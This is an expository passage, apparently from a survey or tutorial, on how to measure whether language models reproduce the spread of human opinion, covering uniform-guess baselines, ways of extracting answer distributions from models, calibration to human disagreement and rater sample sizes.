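The problem gets worse when researchers use one model's answers to rank groups of people. Suppose a model gives 20 percent to each of five options on every question. If country X answers (0.25, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15), the model's alignment score is 0.95. If country Y answers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0), it is 0.60. The model appears to represent X far better than Y, even though its answers contain equally little information about both countries.

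Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer to questions from the World Values Survey, without naming a country. They compared its estimates with the actual answers in 66 countries and regions. The estimates were closest to the answers from the United States and second closest to those from Mongolia, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training.

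The uniform guess explains most of this result:

| | Model's alignment score | Uniform guess | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The last column applies the SimBench idea to the alignment score by dividing the model's improvement over a uniform guess by the largest possible improvement. Mongolia and the United States have almost the same raw score, but they are far apart once we account for how evenly each country's answers are spread.

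Liu and colleagues don't rule out that the model's answers resemble Mongolian opinion, and a model can learn about Mongolia from English text. Mongolia ranked second with this model but 15th and 18th with two others. But Mongolia's uniform score of 0.863 depends only on the survey, so any model with fairly flat answers will appear to match Mongolians well.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already shown that the pattern was general. Once they averaged over different orders of the options, models spread their answers fairly evenly across the options, whatever the question. Even GPT-4, the model whose answers were closest to people's, was closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only six of 25 questions. Each model seemed to best match the groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

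They found the same pattern in the polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used, which casts doubt on part of the earlier result. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models aligned best with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. These groups had the answers closest to uniform in the income, political and religious categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, had the answers furthest from uniform in their categories. The scores may therefore reflect how divided each group is more than whose views the models absorbed.

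Flat predictions also do well on individual contested items. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments that leave a step unstated, points out that a model can predict about 0.5 for every tweet and still be close to the vote on the disputed ones. The paper therefore also checks whether the model is most uncertain about the tweets that divided people most, a test on which a model that is equally unsure about every tweet can't do well.

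### Choosing a measure

For scenarios with two options, total variation and Wasserstein distance are equal, so either can be used. Researchers can report the average distance next to the distance for a 50–50 guess. They should calculate the distance for each scenario before averaging. If a model's share is 20 points too high on one scenario and 20 points too low on another, its average share matches the human average even though its average distance is 20 points.

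With three or more unordered options, total variation is usually the best choice because it is finite and easy to explain. On a rating scale, Wasserstein distance is better, but also reporting total variation helps catch models that always give the same middling answer.

Kullback–Leibler divergence and cross-entropy make sense when the worst error is to leave out a view that people hold, for instance when a company wants to know who might object to a decision. A paper that uses either measure should say how it treats zero probabilities, and one that uses Kullback–Leibler divergence should also say which distribution comes first.

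Comparing countries or other groups requires a separate baseline for each one. If only a handful of people answered each scenario, even a perfect model will show some distance from their answers, so 0 is not a realistic target.

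## How is a distribution of answers obtained from a model?

A poll finds the share of people who choose each answer by asking each respondent once and counting. A model has no respondents to count, so researchers must choose another way to obtain these shares, and the choice can determine how closely the model appears to match people. On the same survey questions, GPT-4 matched the human distribution much better than a uniform guess under one method and much worse under another.

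Most of these methods can measure either the model's own answer or its prediction of how people would answer, depending on how the prompt is worded.

### Next-token probabilities

The most direct method is to read the model's probabilities. The researcher lists the options by letter, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and records the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose in the expenses case "A" (report) gets 0.60, "B" (keep quiet) gets 0.15, and the remaining 0.25 goes to other tokens, such as the first word of a refusal. The researcher usually drops the remainder and rescales the other two, which gives 0.80 and 0.20. Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues used this method.

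Reading the probabilities of the answers directly from the model takes only one run and has no sampling error. But rescaling those probabilities to sum to one hides how often the model would have given an answer outside the listed options, and many companies reveal only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The method also takes more computation if answers are longer than one token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives the example of 300 airport codes, which would take 300 to 900 passes through the model for a single distribution.

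The probabilities describe the model's own choice if the prompt asks "What would you do?", but if it asks how a typical Democrat would answer, they describe a prediction the model makes by playing that role.

### Repeated sampling and the marginal action likelihood

A researcher who can't see the probabilities can estimate them by running the prompt many times and counting the answers. Scherrer and colleagues did this in MoralChoice, their survey of two-action scenarios. They estimated the *action likelihood*, which is the total probability of all replies that express a given action, so "A", "I would choose A" and a sentence restating the action all count towards the same total. For each ambiguous scenario, they drew ten replies to each question form at temperature 1 and sorted them with text-matching rules.

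They used several question forms because models react to wording and to the order of the options. One template asked the model to answer A or B, another to repeat the action it would take, and a third to say yes or no to preferring one action over the other. With both orders of the actions, that makes six forms. The *marginal action likelihood* is the average over them:

p(action) = Σ p(z) × p(action | form z)

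Here p(z) is the weight of form z. Scherrer and colleagues gave each form a weight of one sixth, though they note that the researcher chooses the weights and that this choice can change the result.

An average like this can mislead. Suppose a model always picks whichever action comes first. Its likelihood for "report" is 1 in three forms and 0 in the other three, so the average is 0.5. The model looks torn, although it never wavers on any single form. To catch such cases, the team calculated two further measures, which together make up the entropy of the average:

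entropy of the average = average entropy within a form + inconsistency between forms

The model that always picks the first action has a total entropy of 1, all of it from answers that change with the form of the question. A model that picks each action half the time in every form also has a total entropy of 1, but all of it comes from uncertainty within each form. On clear-cut scenarios, OpenAI's smallest models had high entropy mainly because their answers changed with the form, while the smallest models from Google and the BigScience project were unsure in every form.

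MoralChoice asks what the model would do or prefer, so it measures the model's own choice. If a model gave no valid answer to some form of a question, MoralChoice entered 0.5, so a model that refused every question would look perfectly undecided.

### Why repeated runs are not respondents

Each of 100 runs uses the same trained model, and the answers vary only because software picks tokens at random, so the runs should not be treated as 100 people. The spread of answers shows how heavily the model's probabilities favour one answer at the chosen temperature.

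van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this spread on dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. They ran four models 15 times on each of 200 dilemmas and calculated the entropy of the verdicts, scaled so that 0 means identical answers and 1 means an even spread over five verdicts. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. Both models read the same dilemmas, about which people disagreed to the same extent, so the two figures can't both be measures of human disagreement.

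Both figures would probably also have been higher at a temperature above 0.4, although people's opinions would have stayed the same.

Repeated sampling with a single prompt misses nearly all of the variation that comes from changing the prompt, so identical answers don't show that a verdict is stable. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1 percent of the full set of 2,939 dilemmas. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, however, 39 percent of its verdicts changed when the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the *system prompt*, the text in which developers tell a chatbot how to behave. For all four models, trivial edits to the story changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the original, while retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent.

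The spread across a model's runs is still useful for finding verdicts that may change when a dilemma is rewritten. Greater spread made a new verdict more likely, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3.

### Panels of models

Answers vary more between models than within one model. In the same study, pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63 to 77 percent of dilemmas. Researchers can use this variation by pooling the answers of several models.

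Russo and colleagues built such a panel from the ten models they had tested individually. For each dilemma, they collected as many verdicts as there were human judgments. After every model had answered, they drew models at random to supply the remaining verdicts. The panel's average gap from the human share was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the best single models.

A panel of this kind pools the models' own choices. Its answers vary because companies use different training data and methods, and there is no particular reason for these differences to match the differences between people. Pooling can also raise scores just by replacing extreme shares with moderate ones, which score well on contested dilemmas whatever the models disagree about.

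### A string of answers or a list of percentages

A model can also write many answers in one reply. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked for strings of 30 letters and counted how often each letter appeared. Each letter can depend on the earlier ones, so a model that has written too few Bs can add more. Separate runs can't be balanced this way because none has a record of the others. But 30 answers give only a rough estimate. Even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

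The simplest approach is to ask the model for the percentages. An answer such as "A: 55%, B: 45%" is called a *verbalized distribution*. When the prompt asks how a group of people would answer, the distribution is a prediction of their answers, as is a series of answers from simulated respondents.

Meister and colleagues first compared the methods on a biased coin. They told the model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the model should give the token "H" a probability of 0.7. The token probabilities were badly off, while the strings and the written percentages were much closer. The prompt contained the right answer, so a lack of information can't explain the failure. For the written percentages, the model only had to repeat that number, so the coin tests sampling more than knowledge.

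They then turned to real opinions, using questions from American and international surveys and ratings of how likely people were to read certain books. The prompts named a group, and half of the conditions also supplied the group's real answers to similar questions. These are the average total variation distances for GPT-4:

| | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Written percentages | 0.229 |
| String of 30 answers | 0.278 |
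| Next-token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Uniform guess | 0.363 |

A researcher who looked only at token probabilities would conclude that GPT-4 did worse than a guess that ignores the question. All three methods covered the same groups, so the difference comes from how the model expressed its answer. Much of the error came from token probabilities that were too concentrated, and rescaling them with a different temperature reduced the distance to 0.273.

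On the American surveys and the book ratings, GPT-4's written percentages had an average distance of 0.204 from the real ones, against 0.250 for crowd workers' guesses. Those guesses are a modest standard. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on people's guesses about other people's opinions.

### Describing a distribution without being able to produce it

Meister and colleagues call this difference the *knowledge-to-simulation gap* and define it as the percentage by which the distance grows when a model writes a string instead of percentages. The gap was 21 percent for GPT-4 and 44 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

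The gap is larger when each answer comes from a separate run. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 runs. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it wrote 70 and 30. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of runs.

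Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. On some tasks, the model favored one answer so strongly that a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, while the company's software allows at most 2. Prompts that explained the bias or asked for step-by-step reasoning helped little. Across five tasks, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.52 for plain sampling, 0.43 for the best of these prompts, and 0.03 when the model wrote out the percentages.

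Post-training seems to be a large part of why models sample unreliably. In the open OLMo 2 models, the sampling distance was 0.236 for the base model and rose at each of three post-training stages, reaching 0.442. Base models were not reliable samplers either, so post-training appears to worsen an existing weakness.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine thinking, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro both by running it ten times per item and by having it write out a distribution. The repeated runs were further from people's answers than the written distributions in the vast majority of experiments, though using only ten runs adds some sampling error. The study used written distributions for its main results because it measured how well models predict the variation in human answers.

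In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models also did better with written distributions, but models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better when answering as individuals. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when answering as individuals and last on written distributions, so a model can learn to produce human-like variation without being able to describe it.

Asking a model for a string of answers can also distort the distribution. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes earlier work in which models asked to flip one coin or 20 coins reproduced human biases about randomness and often exaggerated them.

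### Asking for a mean and a standard deviation

For questions answered on a rating scale, a researcher can ask the model for two numbers instead of a full list of percentages. The model estimates people's average rating and the *standard deviation*, which measures how far ratings typically lie from the average. Software then produces a predicted distribution of people's ratings by drawing a bell curve with those values, cutting it off at the ends of the scale and rounding to the available ratings.

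A bell curve has only one peak, so this method fails when opinion is polarised. In the earlier five-point example, the shares of people choosing each rating were 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, which give a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.84. Even if a model gave both numbers exactly, the curve would put about 30 percent of answers on the middle rating, which nobody chose, and only about 10 percent at each end. The total variation distance would be 0.61, worse than the 0.4 of a uniform guess.

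However, the method does surprisingly well on most moral scenarios. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, compared five methods on 144 scenarios. Half came from earlier research, and half were rewritten versions with a different moral meaning. 727 Americans, representative of the country in age, gender and ethnicity, rated each scenario from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

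For repeated sampling, each model rated every scenario 500 times. The other methods used written percentages, a mean and standard deviation, a longer list of features that included skew and possible double peaks, and a hybrid that averaged the first two of these. The table gives the total variation distance from people's ratings:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
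| Repeated sampling | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Written percentages | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Longer list of features | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hybrid | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Repeated sampling performed worst for every model, but the best method varied. GPT-5 did best with written percentages or the hybrid method, while GPT-3.5 and Qwen did best with a mean and standard deviation. Qwen produced usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, so a simpler request may work better for models that often get the format wrong.

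The result also depends on the choice of measure. Written percentages were slightly worse than repeated sampling by average Wasserstein distance (1.32 steps against 1.22), because GPT-3.5 and Qwen put much of their probability far from people's ratings. For GPT-5, written percentages were still clearly better (0.61 steps against 1.10).

Part of the difference could also come from the question rather than the method, because the prompt for repeated sampling asked for the model's own rating of the scenario, while the prompts for written percentages and for the standard deviation asked how people would respond. This is less of a concern in a second dataset of 36 survey questions about family and gender roles. There, Dillion and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer as one randomly selected participant, so both methods predicted people's answers. With the answers from 32 countries pooled, repeated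 sampling still had a distance of 0.52, against 0.13 for written percentages.

### When the written and sampled answers disagree

A model's written distribution may have a different top answer from its token probabilities. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from a given country. On 37 percent of questions, the most probable letter differed from the option with the highest written percentage.

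Neither method's top answer was consistently closer to people's most popular answer. The written distributions scored better because of their shape. Across a wider set of six models and three datasets, entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, averaged 0.75 for people's answers, 0.85 for the written distributions and 0.32 for the token probabilities, so the written distributions were a little too even and the token probabilities were far too concentrated.

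Liu and colleagues call the token probabilities the model's *behavior distribution* and the written percentages its *knowledge distribution*. They propose mixing them:

mixture = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × written percentages

Suppose the written shares for three options are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and the token probabilities are 0.10, 0.90 and 0. With a weight of w = 0.2 on the token probabilities, the mixture is 0.38, 0.50 and 0.12. The second option now has the largest share, as it does in the token probabilities, but the third keeps most of its written share.

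The mixture weight w is chosen to minimise the distance between the mixture and the written distribution, plus a penalty whenever the mixture's top answer differs from the model's most probable letter. A larger penalty gives the token probabilities more weight. The right weight ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on the book ratings to 0.89 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on American survey questions.

On average, mixing raised the share of questions with matching top answers from 71.6 to 95.6 percent. It also raised the total variation distance from people's answers, from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. Liu and colleagues call this increase slight, but it makes the error about a sixth larger. They chose the size of the penalty by giving equal weight to a percentage point of matching answers and a percentage point of distance. This is a convention, and other weights could also be reasonable.

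The mixture seems useful mainly to people who want a single distribution for both forecasting a survey and describing what the model will output. A researcher who wants only the forecast should prefer the written percentages, which are closer to people's answers. One who wants only to know what the model will output can read the token probabilities or sample from them. The recommendation to report how often the two top answers match, alongside the distance, is more useful because readers can then tell when a good score describes answers the model would seldom give.

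### From a good written score to conduct

A low distance between a model's written percentages and the human distribution shows that the model can report how a group divides on the questions tested. A chatbot could then tell a user that people are split on a question, and a researcher who needs simulated respondents can draw them from the written percentages with a random number generator, much as Meister and colleagues suggest.

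But the score is weak evidence of what the model does when it has to choose, because the prompt never asks for advice. For example, a model could predict the expenses vote perfectly and still tell every user to report their friend.

Even the "behavior distribution" in *Speak vs. Know* records only which letter a model would pick while playing a member of a group. This differs from everyday use, where people seeking advice from a chatbot usually describe their situation and get several paragraphs back. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a dilemma with no instructions, the share of replies that put the narrator at fault fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent, and about a fifth of replies gave no verdict. These figures are rough, because another model sorted the replies into verdicts, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on only 66 percent of it. But the drop is large enough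 that researchers who want to know how a chatbot advises people need to test it on the kind of open request that users make.

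## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated to human disagreement?

Suppose a model gives "report" a probability of 60 percent in the expenses case. That could mean that "report" has a 60 percent chance of being correct, or that 60 percent of people would choose it. Researchers use the word *calibration* for both, and a model that is perfectly calibrated in one sense can be badly calibrated in the other.

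### Ordinary calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days they give a 70 percent chance of rain. A model's *confidence* is the probability it gives to its chosen answer, and the model is likewise calibrated if 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct.

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of its answers that are correct:

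ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, then answers another 40 with an average confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second by 0, so the error is (60/100) × 0.1 = 0.06.

This calculation needs a correct answer to every question. When people disagree, researchers usually use the majority answer.

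### Why a perfect forecast looks miscalibrated

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that measuring calibration against the majority answer penalizes a model for matching human disagreement. Suppose people split 60–40 on every scenario and a model reports exactly those shares. Its top answer is always the majority answer, so its accuracy is 1. Its confidence is always 0.6, so its calibration error is 0.4. A model that always gives the majority answer a probability of 1 has an error of 0, although it gives no probability to the answer that 40 percent of people chose.

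The formula wrongly treats the share of people who choose an answer as the probability that the answer is right. Anyone who knows that 60 percent of people choose "report" should be certain that "report" is the majority answer.

Baan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences, deciding whether one follows from the other. It contains only pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In one pair, an elderly woman "crafts a design on a loom", and people judged whether it follows that she is sewing. Of the 100, 35 said yes, 34 said it was definitely false, and 31 said neither.

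An "oracle" that reported the share of people who chose each answer had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a text classifier, had an error of 0.14, although it picked the majority answer 74 percent of the time. The oracle always picked the majority answer, so its error of 0.25 means only that the most popular answer had an average share of 75 percent. The same effect could explain why Kohli's classifier trained on majority labels had the lower calibration error but was further from the human distribution.

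One fix is to score the model against a randomly chosen person's answer instead of the majority's. The perfect 60–40 forecast then has a calibration error of 0. But calibration error is calculated over groups of scenarios, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If 90 percent of people choose "report" in half of the scenarios and 30 percent do in the other half, a model that always predicts 60 percent has a calibration error of 0, even though it is off by 30 points in every scenario.

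Baan and colleagues define calibration separately for each item. A model is calibrated to human disagreement on an item if the probability it assigns to each answer equals the share of people who give that answer.

### Entropy, ranking and distribution errors

They propose three measures of how far a model is from this standard:

- The *entropy error* is the entropy of the model's distribution minus that of the human distribution. It is negative if the model is more decisive than people are.
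- The *ranking score* is the fraction of items on which the model puts all the options in the same order of popularity as people do.
- The *distribution error* is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Suppose people split 50–30–20 over three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Entropy error (bits) | Same ranking? | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
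| People | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | | | |
| Model E | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | no | 0.20 |
| Model F | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.92 | yes | 0.40 |
| Model G | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 | +0.04 | no | 0.11 |

Model E has an entropy error of 0 because entropy doesn't depend on which option gets which share. Model F ranks the options correctly, even though it gives almost no weight to the answers of half the people. Model G is the closest of the three to the human distribution but ranks the options incorrectly. With only two options, the ranking score is the same as majority agreement. The distribution error is the strictest measure because it is 0 only if every share is right, but it doesn't show whether a model's shares are too concentrated or too evenly spread.

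These measures can show when a standard fix reduces calibration error without bringing a model much closer to the distribution of human answers. Baan and colleagues adjusted RoBERTa's temperature to minimize calibration error, which fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and a sample of 20 human votes per item had a far lower error. The adjustment removed some of the worst errors, but it also reduced the number of items on which RoBERTa matched people almost exactly. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, so RoBERTa went from too confident to too uncertain. The ranking score stayed at 0.62 because changing the temperature never changes the order of the options.

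### Variance correlation

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know which scenarios will divide people, for instance to send those to a human reviewer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, measure this with *variance correlation*. If a share p of people choose one of two options, the variance is

variance = p(1 − p)

The variance of people's answers to a two-option question is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when the vote is even. Variance correlation is the correlation, across scenarios, between this variance and the variance the model predicts.

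Variance, like entropy, doesn't show which option most people chose. If 20 percent of people choose "report" and a model predicts 80 percent, both variances are 0.16, even though the model predicts the wrong majority. Correlation doesn't measure whether the model predicts the right overall level of disagreement. Ni and colleagues give the example of two items with human shares of 0.4 and 0.5, for which a model predicts 0.1 and 0.2. The model correctly predicts more disagreement on the second item, so the correlation is perfect, but it badly underestimates the disagreement on both.

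A small distance doesn't guarantee a good variance correlation either. Suppose the human shares on two items are 0.33 and 0.40. A model that predicts 0.40 and 0.33 is off by 0.07 on average, and one that predicts 0.15 and 0.40 is off by 0.09, but only the model with the larger error correctly predicts which item is more divisive.

This also happened with real data. Ni and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small text model, to predict how people would split when judging chatbot replies. On a random sample its variance correlation was 0.003, so it could barely predict which items would divide people. But on the most contested items, where at least a third of people chose the less popular answer, its average distance was 0.094, compared with 0.180 for the best large language model. A constant guess of 50–50 would also have beaten the best large language model, because it could never be off by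 more than 0.167 on these items.

### Agreement and calibration on moral scenarios

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compared 22 models with 132 people on its 20 ambiguous scenarios. The models chose between following and breaking a moral rule, so the study tested whether their own choices were spread like people's, not whether they could forecast the split. As in *MoCa*, agreement had three categories, with a split between 40 and 60 percent counting as "ambiguous". The researchers also reported the average gap from the human share and the cross-entropy, both of which are better when lower:

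| | Agreement | Average gap | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.273 | 2.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 1.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.45 | 0.261 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.412 | 3.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement of all 22 models but one of the worse cross-entropies. The best cross-entropy came from Llama 2 7B, which tied for the lowest agreement. The researchers attribute Llama 2 7B's undecided answers to noise rather than to any ability to distinguish hard scenarios from easy ones. If they used natural logarithms, as most software does, a constant 50–50 guess would have a cross-entropy of 0.69, which is better than every model's.

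However, agreement and calibration are not necessarily opposed. DeepSeek-V3 had the second-highest agreement and the smallest average gap. Across all 22 models, higher agreement went with slightly smaller gaps (correlation −0.24) but slightly higher cross-entropy (0.29). With so few models, both correlations could be due to chance. Cross-entropy steeply penalizes small probabilities, which probably explains much of the difference between them.

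The study also tested whether models change their answers when people do. In one scenario, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the gang's leader. One variation emphasized the deaths this would prevent, another described the hostages' screams, and a third made the hostages "your family". Across the scenarios, the first kind of change raised the share of people who would break the rule by 8 points, the second by 11 and the third by 12. Most models, by contrast, reacted most when the consequences were emphasized.

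The researchers then correlated each model's shifts with people's shifts across the scenarios. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B had an agreement of only 0.35 on the original scenarios, but its shifts had correlations of 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. GPT-4.1 had a higher agreement, 0.50, but correlations of −0.12 and 0.15. A model that matched people well on the original wording therefore didn't reliably shift its answers as people did when the wording changed.

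I don't put much weight on the figures for single models. Each person saw only one version of each scenario, so about 33 people answered each version. This makes the random error in a shift on one scenario about 12 points, as large as the biggest average shift. Even a model that shifted exactly as the whole population does could get a low correlation. But the study shows why researchers should test changes in context directly instead of inferring the results from the original scenarios.

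### A test on emotion labels

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are uncertain about the same texts as people. They used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with one or more of 27 emotions or "neutral". Four language models labelled every comment 40 times. The correlation between the entropy of a model's labels and that of people's labels was only 0.20 to 0.24. A version of RoBERTa trained on human labels from the same dataset reached 0.47, though its training data may have included some of the test comments.

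Qwen3-8B had the lowest, and so best, Jensen–Shannon divergence of the four language models, at 0.45 against 0.56 to 0.59 for the others. But its entropy correlation was about the same as theirs. It used "neutral" more often than people did, and Inoshita and colleagues conclude that it scored well by avoiding large errors, not by tracking people's uncertainty. They found the same pattern in a second dataset, where people rated emotions on scales from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B had the lowest average error, but its ratings varied much less than people's ratings and followed human ratings less closely than GPT-5.4-mini's did.

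The low correlations may partly reflect how the study measured uncertainty. If every annotator marks a comment as both "joy" and "love", the entropy is 1 bit even though nobody disagrees. Entropy in this dataset therefore reflects both disagreement between annotators and mixed emotions in the text. Three to five annotators give only a rough estimate of either.

### Confidence, expected split and expected error

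A model can report at least three different things about its uncertainty. In the expenses case, it might be 95 percent confident that reporting is right, expect people to split 55–45, and expect that forecast to be off by about 10 points. All three can be reasonable at once, so the question "How confident are you?" is ambiguous on its own.

Dillion and colleagues tested several such reports on their 144 moral scenarios. Three OpenAI models rated how moral each scenario was, then stated their confidence in that rating from 1 to 7. They also predicted how much people would vary, first on a 1–7 scale and then as a standard deviation. The table shows how these reports correlated with the actual standard deviation of people's ratings and with two kinds of error:

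| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and human variation | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Predicted variation (1–7) and human variation | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Predicted standard deviation and human variation | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Confidence and gap from the average human rating | −0.21 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Confidence and distance of written percentages | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.39 |

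The models were less confident about scenarios that divided people, and their direct predictions of how much people's answers would vary were also fairly informative. But even GPT-5's predictions, with a correlation of 0.53, account for only about 28 percent of the variance in human disagreement across scenarios.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings were further from the human average when it was more confident. But GPT-5's confidence predicted how accurate its written percentages were, perhaps because scenarios with less disagreement are easier to forecast.

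Dillion and colleagues conclude that models are poor at estimating their own error. The scenario results can't fully support this, because the researchers asked models how confident they were in their own moral ratings, not how far those ratings or the written percentages would be from people's.

The survey questions about family and gender roles are a better test because the models predicted the average human answer and gave a confidence level for that prediction. Across 36 questions in up to 32 countries, higher confidence went with smaller errors for Llama 3.3 70B (correlation −0.22) but had almost no relationship with error for GPT-4.1 (−0.04). When the countries were pooled, GPT-4.1's errors were larger on the questions where it was more confident (0.35), although this result is based on only 36 questions.

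GPT-4.1 did better at predicting which countries it would get wrong. Its errors were smaller in countries where its average confidence was higher (−0.42). This could help a researcher decide where to collect human answers first, but a rating from 1 to 7 doesn't give the size of the error. To test whether a model can predict the size, researchers would have to ask it for the expected error in percentage points and compare that with the actual error.

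## How many people must answer, and how good can a score be?

The measured distance between a model's answers and people's answers depends on which people were asked. If a researcher put the expenses case to 100 people and then to another 100, the share choosing each answer would differ slightly between the two groups. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each human label as a noisy measurement, partly because people make mistakes. But the shares would vary from sample to sample even if everyone answered carefully.

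### How far a sample strays from the population

Suppose 60 percent of a large population would report the friend and 40 percent would keep quiet. If n people answer, the probability that exactly k of them choose "report" is

P(k) = C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With five people, the probabilities of zero, one and two "report" answers add up to 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317, so the majority of the five differs from the population's majority about 32 percent of the time. On scenarios like this one, a model that always gave the population's majority answer would score only 68 percent on majority agreement.

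The shares are unreliable too. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split in the population has an expected total variation distance of about 0.17 from the answers of five raters. The distance is 0.09 with 20 raters and 0.04 with 100, so halving it takes about four times as many raters. The distance also grows with the number of options. If five options are equally popular, a perfect model has an expected distance of 0.33 from the answers of five raters and 0.08 from those of 100.

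Small samples also make people seem to agree more than they do. The variance p(1 − p) calculated from five answers is on average 20 percent too low. This makes it hard to tell which scenarios divide people. In the sentence-judgment data with 100 votes per item, Kohli compared the entropy of small random samples of votes with the entropy of all 100. The correlation was 0.44 with three votes, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with 20.

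### The number needed depends on the measure

Kohli also trained classifiers on shares calculated from different numbers of votes. Three votes per item gave 81 percent of the improvement in Kullback–Leibler divergence that 100 votes gave over majority labels, but only 51 percent of the improvement in entropy correlation. With 20 votes the figures were 94 and 89 percent. Kohli's explanation is that the divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few people can estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares.

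Telling two models apart can also take many raters per item. In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), it took at least 25 raters per item to separate two models by average absolute error, even with 1,000 items.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that evaluations usually use three to five raters. They built one artificial model by resampling real people's ratings, and a worse one in the same way but with 30 percent of its answers scrambled. On datasets about unsafe chatbot conversations and offensive text, measures of the full distribution often worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item. On toxic comments, 10 to 20 were often enough.

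Pandita and colleagues also found that studies overstate their certainty if they ignore that the same people rate many items. Suppose five people answer all 200 scenarios in a test and three of them are unusually strict. The share of strict answers will be too high throughout the test, and adding scenarios won't fix that. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. Once the researchers accounted for this, they needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 to tell the two models apart by majority agreement.

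### When an untruthful answer gets the best score

Sampling error can also favour the wrong model. Suppose 70 percent of the population would choose "report", but only one person answers. A model that gives "report" a probability of q is off by 1 − q if that person says "report", and by q otherwise. Its expected distance is

0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q

The expected distance is lowest when q is 1. It is 0.30 for a model that answers 100 percent and 0.42 for a model that gives the true figure of 70 percent.

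With more raters, the best report is the median of the shares that repeated samples would produce:

| Raters | Best report | Expected distance of best report | Expected distance of truthful 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
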